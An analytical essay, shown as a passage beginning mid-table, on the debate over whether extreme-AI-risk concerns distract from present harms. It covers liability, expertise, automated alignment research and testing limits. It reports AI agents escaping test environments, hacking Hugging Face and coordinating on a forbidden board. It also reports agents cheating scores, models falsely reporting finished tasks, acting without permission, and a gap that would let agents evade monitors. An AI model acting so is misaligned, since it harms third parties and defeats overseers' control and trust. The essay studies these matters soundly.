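| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

"Significant" here means that the result would be unlikely to arise by chance, even after correcting for testing many hypotheses at once. Hoes and Gilardi needed this correction because they had registered 69 in advance.

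The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate risks, and in Study 1 they made people more worried about them. People considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

In Study 2, however, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower. After the correction, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 5.1%, just above the usual limit of 5%. Study 3 had more participants and did not replicate the result. But the figures Hoes and Gilardi report for it imply a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible.

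Participants in the experiments also read only a few headlines once, while the distraction claim is usually about years of news coverage. The questions reminded everyone of immediate risks, a reminder that a newspaper reader who sees only extinction stories doesn't get. Hoes concluded cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

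Warnings about extinction may not be very effective at winning public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around extinction have not produced sustained support, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not relate the story to their own lives. They found that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more than messages about extinction do. If they are right, people who worry mainly about extreme risks have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

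This does not settle the effect on budgets or legislation. People can worry about two dangers at once, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on loss of control has less time for biased hiring software. Officials and foundations may also respond more to a few famous scientists than to the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the debate and treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

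### Money and researchers

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the distraction claim as a causal chain in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws effort away from present harms. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT may have caused the investment as well as the fear, and more investment does not have to mean less work on present harms. The paper finds it more plausible that technology executives cause distraction when they resist regulation and promote self-regulation, but they can do that without mentioning extinction.

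Price agrees that time and money are limited, so he wants people to study short-term and long-term risks together. He also argues that a grave enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That argument is a good reply to an editorial calling for an end to the discussion, but it doesn't settle how to divide a budget.

Whether work on present harms loses money depends on whether total funding grows. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on AI, all of it on present harms. If warnings about extreme risk persuade it to spend $30 million, split equally between present harms and extreme risk, work on present harms gets a smaller share but $5 million more. If the total stays at $10 million, the same split leaves that work with $5 million less.

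The available figures do not show a collapse in funding for work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023, after that spring's extinction warnings, it gave the institute $1.1 million over two years, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. Its annual support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from about $110,000 to $440,000 between grants made in the same two years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work largely on present harms. But these are a few grants from a few donors, and nobody knows whether they would have been larger without the warnings.

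*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within AI safety or within AI ethics, and a handful of authors provided most of the links between the two fields.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) looked at the subjects of 3,555 papers. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and tangible harm, while safety papers focused on anticipating risks from new capabilities. But both fields were concerned with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

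These studies show that safety and ethics research are separate, but not that one displaces the other, since both fields could grow while ignoring each other. Showing displacement would require evidence that safety research slowed the growth of ethics research. This is unlikely across AI research as a whole because safety research is so small. By the *Science* paper's estimate, safety papers are at most 3% of AI publications, so even if safety research doubled, nearly all its new researchers could come from work on capabilities. Displacement is more plausible within a single funder or government office that handles both subjects on a fixed budget.

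In their *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues ask for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That money would come mostly from work on capabilities, but the request could still disappoint AI ethics researchers. It does not specify how to divide the third between safety and ethical use, so a company could spend almost all of it on extreme risks and still meet the request.

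### Laws on both kinds of risk

Legislators have worked on both subjects:

| Legislature | Present harms | The most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Delays duties for high-risk uses; bans AI-made intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026 | Powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models begin in August 2026 |
| California | Bans firing decisions made by AI alone | Law on frontier developers, 2025 |
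| Illinois | Bars employers from using AI that discriminates, from January 2026 | Requires incident reports and outside audits, from January 2027 |
| US Congress | Law against sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, 2025 | No comparable law |

Critics can point to the EU's delay in regulating high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applicants. The AI Act of 2024 places duties on these uses, but a 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Job applicants must therefore wait more than a year longer for protection, while regulators can already act against the makers of the largest models.

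But the powers over those models began on a date the Act had set in 2024, so nobody moved them ahead of the protections for job applicants. The rules for general-purpose models also cover copyright, which is a present concern. Other explanations for the delay are that companies had complained about costs and that the technical standards they needed to comply were late.

The new bans do not prove that talk of extreme risks is harmless either. Casper and Mindermann report a steep rise in the misuse of AI to make sexual images, and that rise could have led to the bans whatever legislators thought about extinction. Perhaps legislators would have passed more such rules if they had spent less time on frontier models. A critic would need evidence such as committee records to show that legislators dropped a protection to make room for rules on extreme risks.

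The same difficulty applies to the American states. California and Illinois have legislated on both employment and frontier models, so addressing one did not prevent them from addressing the other. But this does not show what else their legislatures might have done with the time they spent on frontier models. According to Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, the Illinois frontier law is the first state law to require third-party audits, and it sets fines of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

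Meeting agendas offer the clearest sign that extreme risks and present harms compete for attention. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects close to extreme risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

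Days before the summit, however, President Biden had signed an executive order that addressed discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses and also required reports on the most powerful models. President Trump, whose administration regarded such rules as obstacles to innovation, revoked the whole order in January 2025, ending its protections against both kinds of risk.

### Common causes

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan answered the distraction charge in TIME nine months before the *Science* paper appeared. Brauner was an organiser of that paper, and Chan was later the first author of the September 2026 paper. Their article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023), defends the one-sentence extinction statement, for which they had helped collect signatures. They argue that present harms and extreme risks have common causes, and that treating them as rivals makes those causes harder to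 address.

One cause of present harms is that developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of an American health system's program that was supposed to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but used past spending to measure need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the program underestimated how ill they were. The *Science* paper's account of loss of control starts from the same kind of error.

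The other cause is competition with little accountability. The Dutch tax authority used AI-based risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and its false accusations pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. Brauner and Chan say the authority had replaced human judgement for efficiency. They expect the same pressure to weaken human control as AI systems improve.

They propose four remedies:

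1. More public control over computing power and data.
2. Independent audits, with standards that national agencies enforce.
3. Human oversight of critical decisions, and no use of AI for very risky purposes such as lethal autonomous weapons.
4. Less spending on making AI systems smarter, and more on safety, transparency and the study of their social effects.

The two kinds of harm do share causes, but not every remedy works for both. Monitoring large amounts of computing power would not have exposed the hospital program or the Dutch risk profiles, since neither needed a supercomputer. Human oversight might have helped in the Netherlands if officials had been willing to overrule the software. Brauner and Chan admit that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction risk, and they do not say which remedy should come first if a government can afford only one.

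Audits are Brauner and Chan's best example. Outside auditors have already found bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope that auditors could one day catch an AI system evading human control. That would be much harder. An auditor can compare the hospital program's predictions with how ill patients actually were, but may miss a dangerous ability that does not appear during a test.

Present harms could also make extreme risks worse. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI systems can damage society and politics in ways that leave humanity less able to deal with other existential risks, even if nobody builds an AI system that escapes human control. The paper gives few numbers, and its conclusion calls for estimates of how likely each route to existential risk is. But if the argument is even partly right, authors who care only about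 extreme risks still need measures against present harms.

The auditing rule that Bengio and colleagues propose in *Science* is for frontier developers, so it would not have applied to the Dutch tax authority or the American health system. It would need to be broader to cover such cases, for example by including any system, whatever its size, that is used to decide about welfare, medical care or jobs.

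## Who is held responsible, and whose expertise counts?

An audit of the Dutch tax authority's software would have done little good unless somebody had to answer for the faults it found. AI ethics researchers object that warnings about loss of control make it harder to say who is responsible. Readers of a headline about an AI system that has "escaped" may think about the system and forget the people who built it, tested it and connected it to the internet.

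Gebru, Bender and their co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, raised this objection on 31 March 2023 in a statement on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). They were responding to the pause letter of three days earlier, not to a roadmap. They wrote that describing automated systems as if they had minds "misattributes agency", and that accountability belongs with the builders. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for their products' outputs.

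Gebru made the objection in legal terms in her October 2026 interview with Goodman, accusing AI executives, not roadmap authors, of trying to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligent AI the ultimate "accountability sink", the writer Dan Davies's term for something that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for a decision.

Roughly, they argue that talk of machines acting on their own shifts blame from companies to machines, so regulators and courts go easier on the companies. In their view, this talk does harm even if the machines really are dangerous.

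### Blame and the law

Calling something an agent does not automatically excuse its owner. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo and mauls someone, the keeper generally has to pay even if he was careful, because everyone knows tigers are dangerous. Employers also pay for harm their employees do at work, even though employees are agents in the fullest sense. But an employer can often avoid paying if the employee was pursuing his own business at the time.

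Describing an AI agent as rogue could therefore help a company if a court treated the agent like an employee, but hurt the company if the court treated the agent like a wild animal. Courts have not settled which comparison fits.

Holding a developer responsible for damage may not make it take precautions if victims can rarely prove their case. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of causing $20 million of damage to another company, and spending $1 million to isolate the test would prevent it. The expected damage is $2 million, so a developer that always had to pay for the damage would isolate the test. If victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, the developer would expect to pay $600,000, which is less than the cost of isolation, so it would save money by leaving the test insecure. Isolation is worth its cost to the developer only if there is at least a 50% chance that it would have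 to pay for any damage.

Talk of rogue machines would matter if it pushed that chance below one half, but other factors can do the same. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, explains in Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026) that the opacity of AI systems makes it hard to establish what caused a harm. A judge who had never read about rogue AI would still face that problem. The disclosure rules in the DAIR statement would help with it, however people talk about machines.

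Lina Khan, in *Slippery slop*, supports Gebru's view that the law already applies to AI companies. She cites product liability for defective goods, the general duty not to act negligently, and consumer protection law. Khan formerly chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces some of these laws. She writes that several judges have let lawsuits on these grounds against AI companies past the first stage, and that executives can be personally liable. But she also wants Congress to pass new laws, for example to require testing of advanced systems.

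Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, are warier of laws written for other purposes. They report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government had the power to act, but outsiders could hardly tell what standard it was applying.

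Liability also deters too little when the possible damage exceeds a company's value. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although society would gain fifty times that amount. Lawsuits afterward can't correct this, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to bring them.

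Some critics of the industry also want rules that apply before harm occurs. Ajunwa thinks American law relies too much on enforcement afterwards. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, said the same about social media in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). Their position on this point is close to that of the *Science* paper.

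### Responsibility in the two papers

In the *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues do make AI systems the subject of some alarming sentences, such as those about systems that form coalitions. But they are just as direct about companies, which they say may cut corners on safety while "leaving society to deal with the consequences".

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" proposes that regulators hold frontier developers and owners legally accountable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented, including harm that foreseeably follows from deploying a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict. A developer that knew its agent might do almost anything could not defend itself by saying that it never expected the particular act that caused harm. This is close to the strict liability imposed on keepers of dangerous animals such as tigers, although a careful developer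 might still escape liability by showing that it could not have prevented the harm.

The charge that loss-of-control warnings let companies off is therefore wrong about the text of the *Science* paper, but it has more force against the way such a paper reaches the public. The abstract mentions an "irreversible loss of human control" but not liability, so people who read only the abstract learn about the danger but not about who would be liable. The liability proposal is also narrower than the DAIR statement, which called for accountability for companies that build *and* deploy these systems. The proposal covers frontier developers and owners, and it is unclear whether a bank that rents access to a frontier model counts as an owner.

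The September 2026 paper is more exposed to the criticism because its central subject is a feedback loop. Chan and colleagues describe the loop with the number *r*, which only describes what would happen if companies chose to hand their research to AI systems and kept going. A reader could easily miss that choice and think of an intelligence explosion as an event nobody chooses. But if governments adopt the paper's proposals, reports on how much research AI systems do and auditors inside the companies would leave a record of what managers knew and when. A court would need that record to find the managers negligent.

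### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack. Many escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which OpenAI asked to investigate, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

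LeCun blamed bad engineering and saw nothing to fear. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible rather than a group of agents, Perfil reports. Both deny that the machines are to blame, but Bessent concludes that companies must answer for what happened.

David Krueger, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, took the break-ins as evidence that control is weakening. He told Democracy Now! that people should expect such break-ins when developers understand their systems so little: "We just don't know how to build it safely."

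Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation but is not an author of either paper, went further, writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted in Futrelle, 2026, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*).

These readings mostly answer different questions, so all three can be true. LeCun's is about the cause, Bessent's is about who should answer for it, and Krueger's is about what to expect next. Gary Marcus combined two of them in an interview on Iowa PBS, saying that AI systems are clearly getting more powerful and that OpenAI "really screwed up" by neglecting isolation and monitoring. He read out a message in which an agent noted that it was attacking a third party, potentially outside what was intended. Someone watching the messages might have stopped the attack, but the agents also carried on after one of them had noticed the problem.

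LeCun and Krueger do disagree about whether good engineering will be enough. The break-in tested only one of four combinations:

| | Leaky, unmonitored environment | Secure, monitored environment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents of July 2026 | Break-in | Probably no break-in, if LeCun is right |
| Much more capable agents | Break-in very likely | Unknown |

The case in the bottom right corner matters most for extreme risk, and July's events provide little evidence about it. Futrelle reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their agents. Either careless practice across the industry or a general increase in agents' abilities would explain this. OpenAI's later pauses after further incidents suggest that a secure environment is harder to provide than talk of basic precautions implies.

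Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has made the fullest case that the rogue-agent story serves OpenAI. She once worked on safety at OpenAI and has audited safety systems for nuclear plants. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she says OpenAI trained the agents to hack, gave them an impossible task and the tools to attack, and did not monitor them. By her account, OpenAI admits in its own report that it had not taken minimum security precautions. She thinks talk of machine intent absolves the company and advertises its product as unstoppable.

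OpenAI's public statement gives her some support. It first says that "the behavior of our models" fell well short of what the company wanted, which seems to blame the models, and only then says that the incident should never have occurred.

Khlaaf also criticises METR's investigators for drawing conclusions from the agents' messages and written reasoning without the system logs. Messages and reasoning may not show what the software actually did. Some messages spoke of sacrifice for the good of the group, which disturbed many people. Khlaaf thinks the agents may have been imitating hackers' message boards from the early 2000s that were in their training data. This is a reasonable ground for doubting claims about the agents' motives, but a weaker one for doubting concerns about control, because an agent imitating a hacker can still break into a company.

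Khlaaf accepts that AI could have a runaway and catastrophic effect. She points out that the reactor at Chernobyl went out of control and nobody thinks it was intelligent. The *Science* paper is compatible with most of this. Its statement that a system "pursues a goal" need only mean that the system keeps choosing actions that lead to some result, which helps an engineer predict what it will do next. It does not imply that the system is to blame. Max Tegmark's description, also on Democracy Now!, of AI systems with goals "on their own" is easier to misread, since OpenAI had set the task.

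Khlaaf says she has never seen AI companies or safety laboratories propose regulation as strict as that for nuclear power. The *Science* paper comes fairly close. It proposes licences, auditors and a power to halt development, and cites nuclear energy as a model of oversight. Khlaaf wants compulsory audits too, by auditors the company has not chosen, who can see everything relevant, including how the company works.

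Officials largely kept the blame on OpenAI in their statements, despite the rogue-agent story. Bessent did not believe the story, and Khan called for immediate action against AI executives. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* quotes Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, who wants liability or criminal sanctions for companies whose AI does illegal things. Proving a case against a company is harder than blaming it on television, though. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed an emergency moratorium, but he cited competition with China rather than the rogue-agent story.

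A criminal case would be the hardest, because guilt usually depends on what a person intended. Khlaaf says that a researcher whose computer worm got loose and spread would be in a lot of trouble. Robert Morris, a student who released a worm onto the early internet in 1988, was convicted even though he had not meant to cause damage, because he had meant his program to enter other people's computers. Prosecutors might struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers. The critics' worry has a real basis here, because the more independently an agent acts, the harder it is to find a person who intended what it did. A law that punished reckless testing would close this gap without requiring anyone to decide whether the agents had intentions.

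### Who counts as an expert

Khlaaf's experience with reactors was at least as useful for understanding the break-in as knowing how to train a neural network. Emily Bender complains that public debate gives people like Khlaaf too little room. The British magazine Prospect quotes her on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", referring to coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. According to Prospect, journalists too readily believe people from the industry, whether they promote AI or fear it, and put critics in a "sceptics box". Gebru told Duran that reporters ask her how she knows that machine gods don't exist, when they should put the question to the people who predict them.

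Neither was discussing a roadmap, but the complaint is fair about Coxon. He can report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe because he worked at both, but that gives him no special knowledge of whether they are right.

Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a broader criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, which *Science* published ten months before it published the paper by Bengio and his co-authors. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is a sociologist who had led the White House's work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They were responding to the field of AI safety and to the governments that had begun to fund it. They argued that the field could not answer critical questions with its mainly technical agenda, and that limiting current and potential dangers takes a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them.

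Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, rejects attempts to widen the meaning of "AI safety". In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he says they confuse threats to civilisation with arguments about diversity in AI-made pictures. He is right that these are different problems, and combining them in one budget could make it hard to see how little goes to either. But Lazar and Nelson were also writing about potential dangers and how to study them.

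The authors can reply that technical questions, such as whether a test can rule out a dangerous ability or whether training can produce goals that nobody chose, need authors who understand tests and training. The DAIR statement lists people who should have a say, including migrants at digitally monitored borders, gig workers, artists, and the workers who filter disturbing output. A content moderator knows far more than Geoffrey Hinton about what that job does to a person, but has no such advantage on whether training can produce goals that nobody chose.

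Technical expertise, even a Turing Award winner's, does not help decide what risk is acceptable. Suppose experts agree that a system will save 500 lives a year through better medicine, but has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 lives a year, so on average the system saves 400. Someone can accept these figures and still reject the system because the million people at risk never agreed to it, or because the patients live in one country and the likely victims in another. Kak makes a similar point when she says that people should stop looking to "tech luminaries" for answers to social and political questions.

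Bengio and colleagues propose safety cases in which governments, rather than the scientists themselves, set the limits.

In practice the two tasks overlap. Someone has to choose which harms to estimate, and the choice reflects what that person cares about. The estimates also depend on how organisations behave. Before July, an expert on language models could have judged how well OpenAI's agents hack, but the chance of a break-in also depended on whether anyone at OpenAI would be watching. The *Science* paper calls for risk assessment "in a societal context", which is work for sociologists and safety engineers as well as computer scientists. Linguists such as Bender can also help judge whether a message about sacrifice is evidence of a motive or repeats language from old forum posts.

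Both author lists include people from outside computer science. The *Science* paper's 25 authors include the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, and Lan Xue and Qiqi Gao, who study public policy and politics. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher, and Anton Korinek, an economist, co-wrote the September 2026 paper. But nearly all of the *Science* paper's other authors are computer scientists, and nobody on either list gives a trade union, patients' group or community organisation as an affiliation.

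That matters more for the limits governments would set than for the estimates. The *Science* paper calls for AI systems that reflect the values of many populations, but it does not say how those populations would help decide how much risk to accept. Fakti.bg reports that Gebru wants citizens to help decide which technologies companies create and who answers for them. A report from a Stanford Ethics in Society workshop that Lazar co-organised also found that community advocacy groups were missing from much AI safety work, though it left their precise role open. Chan and colleagues go a little further than the *Science* paper by suggesting wider public input. A regulator could start by holding public hearings before it sets a limit, as planning authorities do before they approve a power station.

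## Can step-by-step research and regulation be enough?

A public hearing on acceptable risk helps only if someone can tell the audience roughly how large the risk is. Halt advocates think nobody can do that for superhuman AI, so they would not let a regulator approve such systems one at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the fullest case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's governance researchers have added arguments about testing, and the campaign group PauseAI relies on much the same reasoning. Their case has four premises:

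1. Nobody knows a method that would make superhuman AI safe.
2. People could not recover from the first serious failure.
3. Tests cannot show that a system is harmless.
4. Competition wears down the promises that companies make.

Yudkowsky and Soares were criticising the companies trying to build superhuman AI, not a roadmap. But if they are right, their argument also counts against the *Science* paper, because Bengio and his co-authors think research and regulation could let development continue safely. Skeptics who consider superhuman AI remote can accept all four premises and still see no urgency.

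### Methods for making AI safe

Yudkowsky and Soares write that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them, and that nobody can tell a system's goals from the billions of numbers that training adjusts. They compare training with evolution. Human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food survived more often, but their descendants invented calorie-free sweeteners. An AI system could likewise behave well throughout training and pursue something else once it has more options.

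The best objection is that researchers may find a method before anyone needs it, and that AI systems could help them look. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether AI agents can correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants.

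For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would study earlier research, propose a training method, apply it to a small open-weight model for about half an hour and see the score. The agents could read one another's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model. A monitor read their code and rejected any method that used the test questions.

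Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap. They combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one of two tests and none on the other would score zero, although an ordinary average would give it 40%.

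The agents raised the scores for all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight safety researchers had proposed methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

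An improved score can still leave much of the fault in place. Chen and colleagues used two single runs on giving in to users' beliefs to see which parts of their set-up mattered. The full set-up closed 23% of the gap in one run and 29% in the other.

The experiment most relevant to halt advocates used one model to train a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 are two points apart on Epoch's index of capabilities, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Success across such a small gap is little evidence that the method would work on a system far more capable than the one training it.

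Chen and colleagues also point out that their agents can only work on faults that people have learned to measure. They did not test whether the improvements survive heavy further training on other tasks. Some faults may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days. Experiments on those faults would be slow, and safety research could fall behind capability research as a result. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents did little to avoid detection. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic, though the team has published its code and benchmarks for others to check.

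In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why success with measurable faults may not carry over to the rest of the problem. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute and are not calling for a halt. Some research tasks, such as proving a theorem, have answers that experts can check. Others, such as deciding what tests on weaker models imply about a stronger one, have no clear criteria, and people's judgements about them often err in the same direction.

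An agent that learns from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such an agent could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive. They cite developers' own figures as early signs of trouble on hard tasks. When a coding task is impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reports finishing the task 29% of the time.

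They also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose five studies each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If they fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if all five depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance of missing the system is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times as high. Agents that run on the same model and learned from the same data are likely to share such assumptions.

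Bowkis and colleagues respond with a research programme that includes work on splitting tasks people cannot judge into parts they can. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to solve the problem, and that people would have to trust a stronger system before they had the solution. The automated study weakens this argument somewhat, because useful safety research evidently does not require a superhuman system. It does not refute the argument, because the agents worked on the part of the problem where people can already recognise success.

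Bengio and his co-authors concede that no adequate method exists yet and that research may not produce one in time. They therefore disagree with halt advocates mainly about how likely a breakthrough is and what companies should be allowed to do in the meantime.

Halt advocates can also support the research. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, co-wrote *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025). He can think without contradiction that the research is worth doing and that companies should not build superhuman AI until that research is finished, just as a doctor can support both vaccine research and closing schools in the meantime.

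### Failures that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers have to invent and test every safety method before AI systems are capable of defeating humanity, but the methods have to work on the first attempt once the systems are that capable. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot retrieve after launch to replace a valve.

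The premise is partly true by definition, since people cannot correct a permanent loss of control. But critics can dispute whether it would come without useful warnings. AI systems improve gradually, and developers might learn enough from smaller failures to prevent a large one.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually works like this. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. That mistake harmed nobody, but if a safety assessment is overconfident, a company may deploy the system before anyone finds the error.

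OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports both sides. It tightened its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, yet in September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while evading its monitors.

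The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both organisations it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

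A supporter of the step-by-step approach can say that OpenAI learned from a recoverable failure and then looked for the next weaknesses and found them. A halt advocate can answer that the repairs made after July did not prevent the September escape, and that the agents in the later exercise reported what they found because OpenAI had asked them to. These incidents make it more likely that warnings will come before any catastrophe, but they are much weaker evidence that companies will learn enough from those warnings, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

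### What tests can show

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI describe the limits of testing in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024). Tests can establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum, because a model that fails a task may only have needed a better prompt or tool. Barnett and Thiergart still consider tests valuable, especially against misuse, but do not think anyone should rely on them as the main protection.

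Bengio and colleagues agree with them almost completely on this point. They write that tests for dangerous capabilities "cannot reliably rule them out", because an ability missing in one test may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. They add that an advanced system may behave differently during evaluation.

Even an honest system would be hard to prove safe. If a model completes 1,000 independent trials without doing anything harmful, testers can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful acts is below about 0.3%. If users give it 10 million tasks, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 harmful acts. Testers would need about three million trials without a harmful act to be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million. These figures assume that the trials are a fair sample of real use, which they are not if the model can recognise a test.

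Tests may still be good enough to stop many unsafe systems, and this is the best objection to the premise. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal's, gives details from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe.

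Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. In this case, the more capable model was also less trustworthy. The tests revealed this because the model misbehaved during them, and a system that hid the same tendencies would have passed.

Because testing has limits, Bengio and colleagues ask for large safety margins. If a model must not be able to make a pandemic pathogen, regulators would stop development well before tests show that it can. A margin helps if an ability grows gradually and tests underestimate it by a fairly steady amount, but less if the ability appears suddenly or the system conceals it.

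### Safety cases for superhuman systems

Bengio and colleagues accept that tests have these limits and that research may not succeed in time. This creates a problem for safety cases, because a developer arguing that a superhuman system is safe would have to rely on tests that cannot rule out danger, training methods that may not work, and reasoning that a regulator may be unable to follow. Halt advocates conclude that the safety case procedure would give a dangerous project official approval without making it any safer.

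The reply is that developers bear the burden of proof, so a developer that cannot show its system is safe must not proceed. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the available methods, a competent regulator would reject every safety case for a superhuman system, so the rule alone would produce a halt. If they are wrong, a developer could eventually make a sound case and go ahead. PauseAI would similarly end its pause once developers can show that such systems are safe.

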